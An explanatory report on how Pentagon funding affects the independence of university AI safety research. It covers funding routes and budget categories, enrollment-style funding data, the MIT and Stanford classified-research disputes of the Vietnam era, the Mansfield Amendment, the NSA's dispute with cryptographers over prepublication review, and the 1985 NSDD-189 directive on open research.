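# Defense ties and the independence of university AI safety research

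## What independence means, and how defense money reaches a university lab

AI safety research aims to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems reliable, understandable and controllable, and to measure whether they are. AI companies do much of it, but university researchers do a good deal too, often at institutions that take research money from the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since 2025). The Pentagon has supported university work on AI since the 1950s, according to Pyati's *How Universities Shaped Artificial Intelligence to Support National Defense*, an article for the Association of American Universities, which represents many of the universities that receive the money. All branches of the military now use AI, for jobs ranging from recognizing targets to managing supplies, and some defense programs, such as AI Forge (2026), fund AI safety research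 itself.

Suppose a professor evaluates a language model, testing what it can do, how it fails and how dangerous it is. The Pentagon uses the model or is thinking of buying it. The Pentagon is also a major sponsor of research at the professor's university, though it may not fund the professor's own lab. How far can outsiders rely on what the professor reports?

The University of Texas at Austin comes fairly close to this arrangement. Its researchers spent $393 million of Pentagon money in fiscal 2025, the fourth-highest figure in the country, according to UT News' *UT Holds No. 1 Ranking for Research Funded by National Science Foundation* (2026). The university also has an institute that works on making AI models more accurate and dependable, funded by the civilian National Science Foundation (NSF). The university has a lot to lose by annoying the Pentagon, one of its largest sponsors. This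 is usually called an institutional conflict of interest, meaning that the university's own money or relationships could sway research done there. It is not evidence that defense money has affected the institute's work.

### Four things people mean by independence

Arguments about defense money often go in circles because one side is talking about censorship and the other about bias. Four things are at stake, and any one of them can fail while the rest hold:

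- Agenda independence is researchers' freedom to choose their questions without steering by a sponsor. Example of failure: a lab that wanted to study how chatbots mislead teenagers works on image recognition for drones, because that is where the grants are. It publishes everything, its results are right and readers believe them.
- Publication independence is the freedom to publish results, including unwelcome ones, without a sponsor's permission. Example: a team picks its own question, finds a serious flaw in a model, and then waits a year for the sponsor to clear the paper.
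- Independence of judgment means reaching the conclusion the evidence supports, whatever it costs the researcher or the university. Example: a professor with a free choice of topic, and nobody vetting the paper, rounds a borderline result up to a pass because a big contract is up for renewal. Nobody notices.
- Credibility is whether outsiders have reason to believe a finding, and whether they do. Example: an evaluation is honest, open and correct, and journalists shrug it off when they learn who paid for the building.

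A university's credibility depends partly on how people outside the lab see it, so the university can lose credibility without being biased, or keep it for years despite poor judgment.

Some of the four are easier to check than others. The contract shows whether the sponsor has a right of prepublication review, which means seeing papers before they appear and may include the right to comment on, delay or forbid them. Steering of the agenda is harder to spot, since each project looks reasonable by itself and the pattern appears only across a field. Bad judgment is harder still to spot, because a single paper rarely reveals it and most of the useful evidence comes from comparing many studies with different sponsors.

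### Who signs, and who can end it

Defense money reaches university labs by several routes, which differ in how much control the Pentagon keeps. In the United States, the professor is almost never a legal party to the funding agreement. An official in the university's research office signs it, and the university takes on the obligations.

| Route | Who signs | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Grant to a professor's project | A Pentagon grants officer and the university | The agency, for a breach or, where the terms allow, because its priorities have changed; the university, by giving notice |
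| Contract | A Pentagon contracting officer and the university | The government, whenever it finds that convenient; the university normally has no matching right |
| Subcontract | The main contractor and the university | The main contractor, which will usually do so if the Pentagon ends the main contract |
| Consortium | The Pentagon and a managing organization, which then signs with members | The Pentagon, for the whole program; the manager, for one project; a member, by leaving on the agreed terms |
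| University-affiliated research center | A military service or defense agency and the university | The government, during the contract or by not renewing it; the university, mainly by declining renewal |
| Joint facility | The agency and the university's leadership, often in several agreements | Either side, on whatever terms they negotiated |

A grant gives the researcher the most freedom. The professor proposes a question within a topic the agency has announced, and must send the agency progress reports. Under a contract, the agency buys more specific work, defined by a statement of work and delivery dates, and the terms can restrict publication.

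University researchers can lose federal grants even if they have published nothing that anyone in government disliked. In 2025 the Trump administration froze more than $2 billion in grants to Harvard and paused or cancelled about $400 million at Columbia, according to The Cipher Brief's *The National Security Rationale for U.S.-Funded Academic Research*, which argues against such cuts. The disputes were over antisemitism and diversity policies.

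A researcher working under a subcontract may never deal with the Pentagon. A company holds the main contract and passes part of the work to a university, along with some of the conditions. The Pentagon's standard clause on releasing information requires contractors to put a similar clause into their subcontracts, so a professor can be bound by a publication limit that officials wrote with a weapons manufacturer in mind. The university can ask for an exemption for its part of the work, but the request has to go through the company, which may not care much whether a paper comes out.

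A consortium extends the same arrangement to many members. The managing organization takes the Pentagon's money, announces topics and hands out projects. Responsible Statecraft's *The military showers universities with hundreds of millions of dollars*, a critical survey of such ties, describes a university consortium for hypersonic weapons research that Texas A&M hosts.

A university-affiliated research center, or UARC, is a university-run laboratory with a long-term Pentagon contract, usually separate from ordinary departments. UT News counts 15 in the country. The one at the University of Texas at Austin makes sonar systems that every US Navy submarine carries. Most UARC staff are full-time researchers without tenure. The separation is meant to keep restricted work in a place where few students go. It protects the openness of the departments fairly well, but it doesn't reduce the university's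 financial dependence, since the money and the reputation belong to the same institution.

In a joint facility, a university and its defense partner share a building, equipment or staff. In 2020 the University of Texas opened a robotics lab with Army Futures Command, the part of the Army that plans new weapons. According to Responsible Statecraft, the Army secretary at the time called it "ground zero for us in our research for the weapons systems" of coming decades. Leaving a shared building is much harder than letting a grant run out, even if the contract allows it.

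### Budget categories and what a lab may publish

The Pentagon sorts its research money into numbered categories, and the number often matters more for openness than the route does.

- Basic research (6.1) seeks general knowledge with no particular product in mind. An AI example would be why neural networks fail on inputs unlike the ones they trained on.
- Applied research (6.2) works toward a recognized need, such as a way for image-recognition software to flag the pictures it is likely to get wrong.
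- Advanced technology development (6.3) builds such methods into components and prototypes and tries them out, perhaps on a drone in a field exercise.

Later categories cover full prototypes and systems on their way into service.

Pentagon policy treats 6.1 work as fundamental research. Under an official definition that goes back to a 1985 presidential directive, this means basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. The policy treats 6.2 work the same way if a university does it on campus, except in rare cases where the results would probably reveal how a military system performs or how to make a critical defense technology. It makes no such presumption for 6.3 work or, as a rule, for applied research at an off-campus UARC.

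By law, only people with a government security clearance may see classified research, and universities generally know when they are doing it. Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is government information that is not classified but whose handling and release are restricted, and universities can more easily start working with it without realizing. A graduate student without a clearance may be able to work with CUI on an approved computer system, then find that a thesis chapter cannot be published until an agency approves it.

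AI evaluation fits these categories awkwardly. Testing a public model for general weaknesses looks like basic or applied research. Once the military has connected the same model to its own data and put it to a specific use, testing it looks much more like 6.3 or later, and a list of the model's failures is also a list of ways to attack it. So even if everyone involved acts in good faith, universities will probably have the most trouble publishing the findings that bear most directly on whether a military system is safe.

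### How much money, and where it goes

Universities spent $10.2 billion of Pentagon money on research in fiscal 2024, up 12.5% from the year before, according to an annual survey by the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), an office of the NSF (*Universities Report 8.1% Growth in R&D Expenditures in FY 2024*, 2026). That was 16% of the $64.6 billion they spent from all federal sources. In 2014, they spent $4.9 billion of Pentagon money, 13% of the federal total. The health department is still a far larger sponsor, at $35.5 billion.

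Computer science depends much more heavily on the Pentagon. NCSES's *Table 11. Federally financed higher education R&D expenditures at institutions* shows that the Pentagon supplied $1.15 billion of the $2.6 billion in federal money for computer and information sciences, or 44%. The NSF came second with $910 million. The Pentagon's share of funding from all sources, including universities' own funds, was about 29%. NCSES has no separate line for AI or AI safety, so these figures don't directly show how much the safety field depends on the Pentagon.

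Universities also vary greatly around the average. The table below draws on NCSES's *Table 18* and *Table 24* for fiscal 2024. The first six rows list the most dependent civilian universities among those with at least $100 million in federal research money, and the other four list well-known centers of computer science.

| University | Pentagon money, $ million | Share of its federal research money | Pentagon money in computer science, $ million |
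|---|---|---|---|
| Dayton | 229 | 95% | 33 |
| Wichita State | 143 | 78% | 0 |
| Georgia Tech | 922 | 76% | 168 |
| Utah State | 206 | 56% | 0 |
| Alabama in Huntsville | 61 | 53% | 27 |
| Johns Hopkins | 1,835 | 51% | 228 |
| Carnegie Mellon | 107 | 38% | 60 |
| MIT | 135 | 23% | 33 |
| Stanford | 99 | 10% | 6 |
| Berkeley | 47 | 9% | under 0.1 |

The Johns Hopkins figure of 51% includes the Applied Physics Laboratory, a UARC that accounts for $2.55 billion of the university's $4.13 billion in research spending from all sources, so it greatly overstates the defense ties of an ordinary Hopkins department. The MIT and Carnegie Mellon figures understate defense ties because they leave out the federally funded defense laboratory each university runs (Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute), which NCSES counts in a separate survey. Berkeley's near-zero figure for computer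 science probably reflects how the money was classified, since its computer scientists share a department with electrical engineers and the university reported $32 million of Pentagon money under engineering.

Other counts give very different totals. NCSES also tracks what agencies commit to universities for science and engineering, and the Pentagon committed $5.1 billion in 2024, half as much. The difference may partly reflect subcontracts, which universities include in their reported spending but agencies leave out of their lists of direct awards. The Cipher Brief repeats a claim by the Association of American Universities that leading research universities conduct over half of the research and development the Pentagon funds. That can't be right for the whole budget. Congress added $4.9 billion to Pentagon research funding for 2026, a 3% rise according to the Congressional Research Service's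 *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding*, which implies a total well above $100 billion. The claim may hold for basic research alone.

Dependence on defense money seems to be growing, at least at some large universities. Pentagon-funded spending at the University of Texas at Austin rose from $249 million in fiscal 2024 to $393 million in fiscal 2025. At Penn State, spending at the largely Pentagon-funded Applied Research Laboratory rose by $48.2 million in fiscal 2025-26, while the university's total research spending rose by only $32.2 million, so research spending elsewhere at the university fell by about $16 million (Penn State 2026). Civilian funding is not keeping up. Of the five agencies whose 2026 budgets the Congressional Research Service compared, only the Pentagon and the National Institutes of Health got increases, and the NSF, computer science's other main federal sponsor,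 did not.

### Why university researchers matter, and who else they depend on

Independence matters here because universities can offer safeguards that AI companies can't. Tenured professors are hard to fire for an unwelcome result. They have a career incentive to publish their findings, and they don't sell the models they test. A company's own safety team may be just as able and honest, but outsiders have to take more of its work on trust. But the university safeguards are weaker than they look from outside, because students and postdoctoral researchers do much of the hands-on work, and they have no tenure and often depend on a single grant.

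Many of these labs depend on AI companies as well. A lab that tests a leading commercial model needs access to it, and the company can set the terms of that access or withdraw it. Companies also give researchers computing credits and hire their students. Little of this would appear in a survey of research spending, so spending figures are a poor guide to this dependence. According to NCSES, businesses of all kinds paid for about 5% of university computer science research in 2024, or $188 million of $3.96 billion.

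Turning down defense money does not by itself make a lab independent, because it may come to rely on company money instead, which brings different pressures. A company that sells a model gains from a favorable evaluation. The Pentagon, as a buyer, has good reason to learn about faults before soldiers rely on the system, and to keep what it learns from adversaries. This suggests that company money is more likely to distort a lab's judgment, while defense money is more likely to limit what it can publish. The argument is weaker once officials have committed to a system and want it to succeed, because they may then want a favorable evaluation as much as the company does.

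## MIT, Stanford and the bans on classified research, 1967 to 1973

Many American universities still have defense research rules that date from the Vietnam War, when students and faculty tried to get weapons work off campus. Two of the best-documented disputes were at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Stanford. Each university parted with a large laboratory and adopted rules against classified research, but still allowed unclassified military research.

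### MIT and its missile laboratory

By 1969 MIT ran two large laboratories that worked mainly for the military. The Instrumentation Laboratory, which the engineer Charles Stark Draper had built up since the 1930s, designed guidance systems for the Polaris and Titan missiles and for the Apollo moon flights. Lincoln Laboratory, which MIT set up in the early 1950s at the Air Force's request, worked on air defense. *In the Public Interest* (Chan, Friedman and colleagues, 2002), a history and policy review by an MIT faculty committee, notes that the university's president at the time did not want classified research on the Cambridge campus, so Lincoln went to a site outside the city. MIT had therefore moved secret work off campus long before the protests began.

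Time's *Universities* reported in November 1969 that MIT received $108 million a year from the Pentagon, more than any other university. Campus departments got $17 million of that, mostly for unclassified work on subjects such as computing. The two laboratories received most of the rest, and MIT's administrators had almost no control over which projects the laboratories accepted.

Fifty senior MIT professors, including the heads of biology, chemistry and physics, wrote in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Founding Document* (1968) that the government's actions in Vietnam had shaken their confidence in its ability to make wise decisions. Faculty and students then planned a protest for March 4, 1969. According to Inside Higher Ed, they disagreed about whether to call it a strike and settled on a one-day research stoppage with meetings about the role of science in the war. In their own *Public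 Statement*, other professors welcomed the discussion but objected to stopping work.

As the protests grew, MIT's president, Howard Johnson, appointed a panel under William Pounds, the dean of the management school, to review the two laboratories. The Pounds panel wanted MIT to keep them and change them. It made four recommendations:

- Look for new projects, especially civilian ones, to balance the military work.
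- Bring the laboratories closer to teaching on campus.
- Cut back classification and the need for security clearances.
- Set up a standing committee to review the laboratories' projects.

The panel also wanted the laboratories to turn down work on prototype weapons except in a grave national emergency. The faculty voted 450 to 11 to try the plan.

The standard was hard to apply. All the panel's members thought that guidance work for Poseidon, a submarine missile with multiple warheads, no longer belonged in a university laboratory because it had moved past basic research. But they disagreed about vertical-takeoff aircraft. Time reported that most members defended that work because the aircraft might speed up civilian travel between cities, while the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that the United States would use them mainly to put down insurgencies. Both sides were predicting how other people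 would use the technology, which no one could determine from the project's paperwork.

In October 1969 the executive committee of MIT's governing board barred new work on systems meant for deployment as weapons. Draper then retired. He said in The Harvard Crimson's *M. I. T. Lab Head Draper Retires Following Shift in Research Policy* (1969) that he had nothing against a laboratory for urban problems but saw no reason to tear down what MIT had already built. His laboratory received about $27 million a year from the Pentagon, half its budget. Johnson announced that the contract for Polaris and Poseidon guidance would not be renewed, and warned that MIT might not find enough money to convert the laboratories to other work, according to The Harvard Crimson (1969). Any large sum would have had to come from Washington, where the Nixon administration was cutting budgets.

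On May 20, 1970, Johnson announced that MIT could not keep running the Instrumentation Laboratory under the board's restriction. MIT renamed the laboratory after Draper, and in 1973 it became an independent nonprofit corporation. The separation was expensive for MIT because the laboratory had been contributing $5 million a year to its general overhead, according to The Boston Globe (1971).

MIT kept Lincoln Laboratory. In The Harvard Crimson's *M.I.T. Gives Up Control of I-Labs*, Albert Hill, the vice president for research, described the lab's work as broader development "not so close to the hardware." But Lincoln had also developed a radar for finding Viet Cong fighters under jungle cover. MIT had set its limit at finished weapons, so Lincoln could stay within that limit while working directly for the war.

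### Stanford and its research institute

The argument at Stanford began over secrecy. In 1966 the administration admitted that the university's electronics laboratories had spent eight years on a surveillance study for the CIA and also held classified military contracts (Leslie 1993, *The Cold War and American Science*). A faculty committee reviewed classified work across the campus and found little evidence that security restrictions had harmed academic life. In 1967 it largely endorsed the existing arrangements.

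Student radicals then turned to the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), which the university had founded in 1946 to do contract research for industry. That work did not cover its costs, so SRI sought military contracts. By 1969 it held $28.7 million in military contracts, compared with the university's $16.4 million. SRI's projects included work on chemical weapons and on counterinsurgency in Thailand.

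On April 9, 1969, protesters occupied the Applied Electronics Laboratory, where most of Stanford's classified work took place. They stayed for nine days and used the print shop to publish exposés of the research done there. They left when Stanford's president threatened to suspend them. The dean of engineering, hoping to prevent harsher restrictions, announced that his school would stop accepting classified contracts. That did not satisfy the protesters, and on April 24 the faculty senate passed guidelines that effectively ended classified research on campus.

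The trustees still had to decide about SRI. Most members of a faculty-student committee had recommended selling the institute to itself, on condition that it give up chemical weapons, counterinsurgency and other "morally offensive" research. A minority wanted Stanford to take control of SRI and convert it to civilian purposes. SRI's staff disliked both ideas. In May the trustees voted to make the institute independent, with no restrictions. Under the terms they presented in January 1970, SRI would pay Stanford 1% of its gross revenue, up to $25 million. At SRI's 1969 revenue, that was $580,000 a year.

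### The arguments, and why secrecy won

Some opponents objected to the purpose of the research. Radical students at MIT held that a university should do no research aimed at killing people. The Science Action Coordinating Committee (SACC), the student group behind the March 4 stoppage, argued that scientists are responsible for what their research produces, and named missiles with multiple warheads among the weapons it opposed. The Stanford protesters wanted to end war research and make Stanford and SRI a center for peaceful research. Altenberg's *A3M (April Third Movement), Stanford University* reproduces the guidelines containing this proposal, which they printed in the occupied building. To these opponents, giving a laboratory a new owner achieved nothing, because the weapons would still be built.

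Other opponents objected to secrecy. Colleagues cannot check a classified result, and students cannot learn from it. Moderates at MIT said that the laboratories' secrecy violated the principle of free inquiry. They also objected, on grounds of agenda independence, that the laboratories drew talent away from work on housing, pollution and transportation. Many of them could accept weapons research as long as MIT did not run it.

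Defenders of classified work also appealed to academic freedom. Frederick Terman, the engineer who had built up Stanford's defense research, and William Rambo of the electronics laboratories said that a professor's freedom includes the freedom to take a secret contract. The 1967 committee agreed, and thought that shutting students out of such work would be paternalistic. A ban does take a choice away from some researchers to keep the university open for everyone else. But the argument is weaker when the choice affects other people, such as a student who can't publish a thesis, or colleagues who must vote on a promotion without seeing the work. In September 1967, Stanford's faculty had already decided against secret theses and against counting secret scholarship toward promotion.

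Terman also doubted that bans worked. He pointed out that Harvard had one and that its professors got around it by doing classified projects as consultants or in cooperation with MIT.

Draper appealed to national need. MIT's leaders had made the same argument since the Second World War, though with some misgivings. Before agreeing to establish Lincoln Laboratory, MIT's president had asked the Air Force secretary to agree that the public interest justified the "severe problems" the laboratory would create for an educational institution.

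People on both sides, including the Pounds panel and the Stanford radicals who wanted to take over SRI, hoped to influence military research from inside. MIT had done this at least once, when the Navy wanted new ways of detecting submarines and the physicist Jerrold Zacharias widened the study to cover the security of overseas shipping and harbors. But Zacharias had changed how the Navy thought about a threat it already wanted to counter, and talking a sponsor out of a weapon it wants is probably much harder.

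It was easier to write a rule about secrecy than about a project's purpose. A research office can check a contract for secrecy terms, whereas the Pounds panel couldn't agree on the purpose of an airplane. Professors who supported the military could also vote for openness without taking a position against the war. Stanford's 1969 resolution therefore covered research that requires secrecy and did not restrict who could sponsor research. Stanford's *Principles Concerning Research* affirms that scholars should be free to seek support "from any source."

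Open military research therefore continued. From October 1969, a group of Stanford graduate students compiled a file on roughly 100 Pentagon contracts at the university. The professors described their projects as fundamental science, while the Pentagon's contract monitors described the same projects in terms of narrower military uses. The difference shows that a project can meet every test of openness while its sponsor has a purpose that the professor doesn't mention. It doesn't show that the money changed what anyone chose to study, since the monitors may simply have been justifying their budgets.

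### The Mansfield Amendment

While universities were restricting classified research, Congress restricted what research the Pentagon could fund. Section 203 of *Public Law 91-121* (1969), the defense authorization act for fiscal 1970, barred the Pentagon from funding any research project without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation." It became known as the Mansfield Amendment, after Senator Mike Mansfield, who said that the Pentagon had spent $400 million in a year on research not tied to its mission, according to Physics Today. The amendment threatened the open, basic research that campus critics minded least, and did not limit weapons research.

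The Pentagon told project managers to write down the military purpose of each project, and officials then reviewed the projects they were already funding. The General Accounting Office, which works for Congress, audited the reviews and found that the officials had no common criteria (*Implementation Of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act Requiring Relationship Of Research*, June 1970). Army headquarters reinstated half of the 28 current projects that its field offices had rejected. The Navy at first rejected 5 of its 200 general physics projects and later rejected 47.

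The military services disqualified 434 of about 6,600 basic research projects. Just over half of these had money for fiscal 1970, totaling $8.8 million, about 2% of the $379 million available. The Navy dropped a 14-year study of how to prevent tooth decay, reasoning that most sailors don't serve for long. The Air Force decided to cancel 26 projects in nuclear physics. The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA) disqualified nothing, although the auditors thought its $9.6 million project on computer tools for behavioral science was questionable.

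The Harvard Crimson's *Bill in Congress Could Cut Back Research Grants* (1969) predicted that the bill probably wouldn't end most of Harvard's Pentagon grants, even though its wording seemed to require that. According to the study *Department of Defense R&D in the University*, the amendment made the Pentagon explain the military relevance of projects at Stanford more carefully but did not significantly change the work. Most of the contracts active there in early 1971 predated the amendment and already met its test.

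The audit may understate the effect, because it covered existing projects and could not count proposals that officials now turned away. The Pentagon also cautiously applied the test to some projects funded with money from earlier years, which the law did not require, according to Physics Today's *Confusion Mounts Over Section 203*. Congress passed a less strict successor on October 7, 1970 (Justia, *2020 US Code*, 2020). It required only that a project have, in the opinion of the secretary of defense, a potential relationship to a military function.

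### What the separations changed

There is little sign that the separations reduced military research. When Stanford closed its Systems Techniques Laboratory, 25 of the staff moved to SRI with $800,000 in contracts. Draper Laboratory later designed guidance for the Trident missiles that followed Poseidon. Its president was chairing a Pentagon task force by 1975, according to Defense Science Board papers. In 2002 Chan and colleagues recommended that MIT build closer relations with Draper, partly to give professors somewhere to do classified research.

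On the MIT campus itself, the Pentagon's share of research funding fell by about half between 1969 and 1983. In fiscal 1969 the two laboratories accounted for almost 70% of MIT's $176 million in research spending, which leaves roughly $53 million for the campus. The Pentagon provided $17 million of that, or about a third. Its share was 16% in both 1983 and 1991, according to MIT News' *'Openness' Needed in MIT Research*. After inflation, the $49.1 million it provided in 1991 was worth roughly a quarter less than the 1969 amount. The restrictions on secrecy can't explain much of this decline, since most of the campus money had already been paying for unclassified work. The Mansfield Amendment and the growth of other sponsors may have contributed.

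Some laboratories also depended on defense funding much more than the average. In 1991 MIT had no classified research on its Cambridge campus, but the Pentagon provided 81% of the support for its Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. The MIT committee that published these figures warned that such laboratories were vulnerable to changes in defense support, and that all sponsored research reflects the sponsor's agenda.

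When Stanford divested SRI and MIT divested Draper, each university gave up its formal authority over the research there. Stanford's trustees could have required SRI to stop its chemical weapons research as a condition of the sale, but chose not to. MIT could no longer apply the Pounds panel's recommendations to Draper. How much real influence either university lost is less clear. MIT had hardly used its authority over the laboratories before 1969, and when it tried, it couldn't find civilian money to replace the missile contracts. MIT kept its authority over Lincoln, where the 2002 faculty committee still wanted active management to protect the independence and quality of the research.

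### The rules in 2026

Stanford's rule is still in force. Under the current version of Stanford University's *Openness in Research* (1969), last revised in 2016, a project counts as secret in any of three cases:

- Some part of the sponsor's documents setting up the project is not freely publishable.
- The sponsor is likely to hold up publication for more than 90 days.
- The work depends so much on confidential data that a team member without access could not take a full part in it.

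A researcher may use export-controlled or similarly restricted information if it is peripheral to the project. The dean of research can approve longer publication delays, but not ones that could hold up a student's thesis.

MIT has a general policy against classified research on campus and against research that needs a sponsor's permission to publish. Most of the policy dates from 1975, and it exempts Lincoln Laboratory. The provost can approve exceptions but had not approved any by 2002. MIT's *14.1 Research Policy and Research Support* still allows restrictive terms only in rare instances under this policy. A 2002 committee wanted a ban without exceptions on classified research on campus, and did not want any student to need a security clearance for a thesis.

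Rules elsewhere range from a complete ban to a case-by-case review:

- Oregon has the simplest rule. Under the University of Oregon's *Research* (1967), which began as faculty legislation in May of that year, nobody may use university resources for classified research. If the government classifies a project that is already under way, the university must end it within a reasonable time, though it may try to get the classification removed.
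- Harvard will not undertake classified research or accept terms that require a sponsor's approval of publications, according to Harvard University's *Openness in Research Policy* (2014).
- New Mexico allows classified research away from university property. Under the University of New Mexico's *E10* (2026), in force since May 26, 2026, faculty members have a right to take part in it, but only at a government contracting agency's facility. They can't use classified data in papers, courses or theses. The policy had stood unrevised since March 1973, and the University of New Mexico's *Proposed changes to E10* (2026) gave compliance with federal law as the reason for updating it.
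- Arizona State can accept classified research on campus if a project passes five tests in Arizona State University's *RSP 404* (1986), which it revised in March 2026. The project must need people or facilities unique to the university and must serve a critical public need during an emergency. Students can't do the work toward a degree, and faculty can't use it to win promotion. The sponsor must pay for any space or equipment set aside for the work, and other researchers must keep adequate access to shared facilities. A faculty committee reviews each proposal, and a management group that includes the university president decides.
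- Illinois had a campus policy from 1968 when its research office proposed opening all three campuses to classified contracts, in order to compete for more defense and energy money. The Illinois News Bureau's *Campus committee to review classified research policy* describes the plan, under which a vice chancellor would approve each contract. Work in Urbana would probably have gone to a secure facility in the research park.

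These differences would matter to a lab that evaluates a language model for the Pentagon under a contract that involves no classified information but lets the Pentagon block publication. The contract would conflict with MIT's general policy and with the rules at Stanford and Harvard. The classified-research policies at Oregon, New Mexico and Arizona State do not cover it, so a lab there would have to rely on another university rule or its own negotiators to protect its right to publish. If the Pentagon dropped the publication clause, none of the six policies would stop the lab from taking the money, even if the Pentagon funded all of the lab's work.

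## Cryptography and the 1985 rule on open research

In the late 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), the part of the Pentagon that breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, grew worried about what professors were publishing on cryptography, the mathematics behind those codes. Unlike the secret research covered by the campus bans of 1969, these papers were unclassified, and the NSA had not paid for them. The resulting dispute led to an experiment with voluntary prepublication review and formed part of the background to the 1985 directive that still sets federal policy on open research.

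### The NSA and the professors

In 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) scheduled a symposium with several papers on powerful new encryption methods. Joseph Meyer, an IEEE member, wrote to warn that the authors and the institute might face prosecution under the Arms Export Control Act. Meyer gave only a home address but turned out to work for the NSA, according to Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, a history of the dispute. The IEEE held the symposium anyway, and the government took no action. Faculty advisers presented some of their graduate students' papers to ensure legal support from their universities. The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, denied that the agency had tried to suppress scholarly work and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted alone.

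In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device that George Davida, a computer scientist there, had invented. Six months later the Patent Office ordered Davida to keep the principles of the device secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The office gave no reason or end date and didn't say whether he could appeal. The government withdrew the order in June 1978, after protests.

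The NSA also took an interest in who funded cryptography research. From 1977 the NSF sent it grant proposals for comment, on the understanding that the NSF would disregard unexplained objections. In 1980 Inman objected to proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of the widely used RSA encryption method. He wrote that open publication of the likely results would seriously harm national security, and suggested that both researchers talk to the NSA about funding instead. Landau pointed out in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency* that mathematicians had been free of government restraint until then. With NSA funding, both researchers could have kept their topics, but their sponsor would not have wanted the results published.

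The NSF funded Adleman in December 1980 on the condition that he report any results that might need classification and hold them back for up to 60 days while officials reviewed them. MIT, where Rivest worked, objected that this condition conflicted with its own policy and was unnecessary, because it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to outside colleagues for comment. MIT apparently minded being required to submit work for review more than it minded the review itself. The two sides agreed on different wording, and Rivest got a grant in September 1981.

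The NSA had good reason to worry that foreign governments might learn from open papers how to build codes it couldn't break, or discover that their existing codes were weak. Code machines also stay in service for decades, and in 1982 the United States was still using some from soon after the Second World War. But secrecy also harmed security, because banks and other businesses needed good encryption to protect themselves from fraud and sabotage. A 1981 study for NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications office, argued that the weakness of civilian systems might become a growing threat to national security.

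### Voluntary review

In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of colleges and universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group to look for a compromise. The NSF funded the group, whose nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel.

The group first considered a compulsory system, under which authors would have to submit every paper on cryptography to the NSA before publication. It rejected this idea partly because it couldn't tell how much secrecy the country needed, having never sought security clearances for its members. It also expected researchers to cooperate more readily with a voluntary system. The trial scheme that it recommended worked as follows:

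1. The NSA consults the technical societies, decides which topics it wants to see and invites authors to send in their manuscripts.
2. An author sends the paper to the NSA and to a journal at the same time.
3. The NSA returns the paper promptly. If it wants changes, cuts or a delay, it explains why as far as it can.
4. An author who disagrees can ask for a review by a committee of five. The NSA's director appoints two of the members and the president's science adviser appoints three.
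5. The author and the journal then do as they like. Neither has to take part in the scheme or follow the NSA's advice.

Davida, a member of the group, wrote the only dissent and opposed any restraints. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research in cryptography from knowledge that applies directly to real systems. He also feared that a voluntary scheme would be a first step toward a compulsory one, and that the NSA could use the group's report to argue for government controls.

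By the time Wallerstein wrote in 1982, about 46 papers had gone through the process. The NSA thought two of them had implications for national security, and in both cases the agency and the authors settled the matter to everyone's satisfaction. This is encouraging, but it's a small sample from the scheme's early days. The figures also don't show how many authors didn't submit their papers, or whether anyone avoided a topic because the NSA would be reading.

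The NSA wasn't entirely satisfied either. It worried about the precedent and about reviewing papers that journals were already considering. Most of all, it feared a "blockbuster" paper, one that reported a radical breakthrough and was published before anyone could stop it. A voluntary scheme offers little protection against this, because a single author who declines to take part could publish such a paper.

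### The Corson report and the directive of 1985

Wallerstein's history appeared as an appendix to *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), usually called the Corson report after Dale Corson, the former Cornell president who led the National Academies panel that wrote it. The panel had to judge whether open science was helping the Soviet Union catch up militarily. It concluded that a good deal of American technology was reaching the Soviets but that very little of it came from universities or open scientific exchange.

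The panel recommended leaving most university research unrestricted and classifying work that clearly needed secrecy. It also described a narrow gray area in between, for technologies that met all of four tests:

- The technology is developing fast, and basic science quickly turns into applications.
- It has direct military uses, or it has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques.
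- Getting hold of it would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
- The United States is the only source, or the other sources are friendly countries with equally good controls.

For federally funded work in the gray area, the panel would let a sponsor exclude citizens of certain countries and see manuscripts when they went to the publisher. The sponsor would have 60 days to ask for changes, and the university would keep the right to publish.

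Officials kept seeking broader controls. Menn reported in Harvard's student newspaper (*U.S. Reverses Policy On Research Rules*) that by 1985 they had proposed publication limits for many federal contracts unrelated to defense. The presidents of 12 scientific associations told the Pentagon that they would not present papers at conferences open only to US citizens.

In September 1985 President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which makes classification the way to control the results of federally funded fundamental research. Each agency has to decide whether to classify a project before it makes the award. If the research is not classified, "no restrictions may be placed upon the conduct or reporting" of it, except where a statute provides for them. Researchers can therefore find out before they start whether they will be able to publish, and an agency can't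 fund open work and then suppress a paper just because it dislikes the results.

Universities were delighted with the directive. John Shattuck, a Harvard vice president who had campaigned against the restrictions, told Menn that they seemed to be over, though he understood that officials still meant to limit exports of information. A Physics Today editorial, *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, called the directive a milestone but said its effect would depend on how officials applied it. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, a more skeptical critique from the period, called the exception for statutes a loophole through which controls could return. This objection had merit, because the Arms Export Control Act, which Meyer had cited in 1977, is a statute.

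The directive applies to federal agencies, but it doesn't stop a university from signing a contract that limits publication. A project under such a contract may no longer count as fundamental research, in which case the directive doesn't protect it.

In 2010 Ashton Carter, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, told officials how to apply NSDD-189 to contracts and grants. The "Carter memo" established the presumption that basic research, and applied research on a campus, is fundamental. Pentagon guidance released in August 2025 reaffirmed both the memo and the directive, according to COGR (2025), an association that advises research universities on federal rules. The guidance includes a decision tool for classifying projects as fundamental or not. When several organizations share an award, officials should keep restrictions off the fundamental part. They should also generally leave students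 out of security reviews. A professor still depends on the contracting officer to follow the guidance when writing the contract.

### How unclassified work becomes restricted

An agency can restrict a project without classifying anything. There are four common ways in which this happens.

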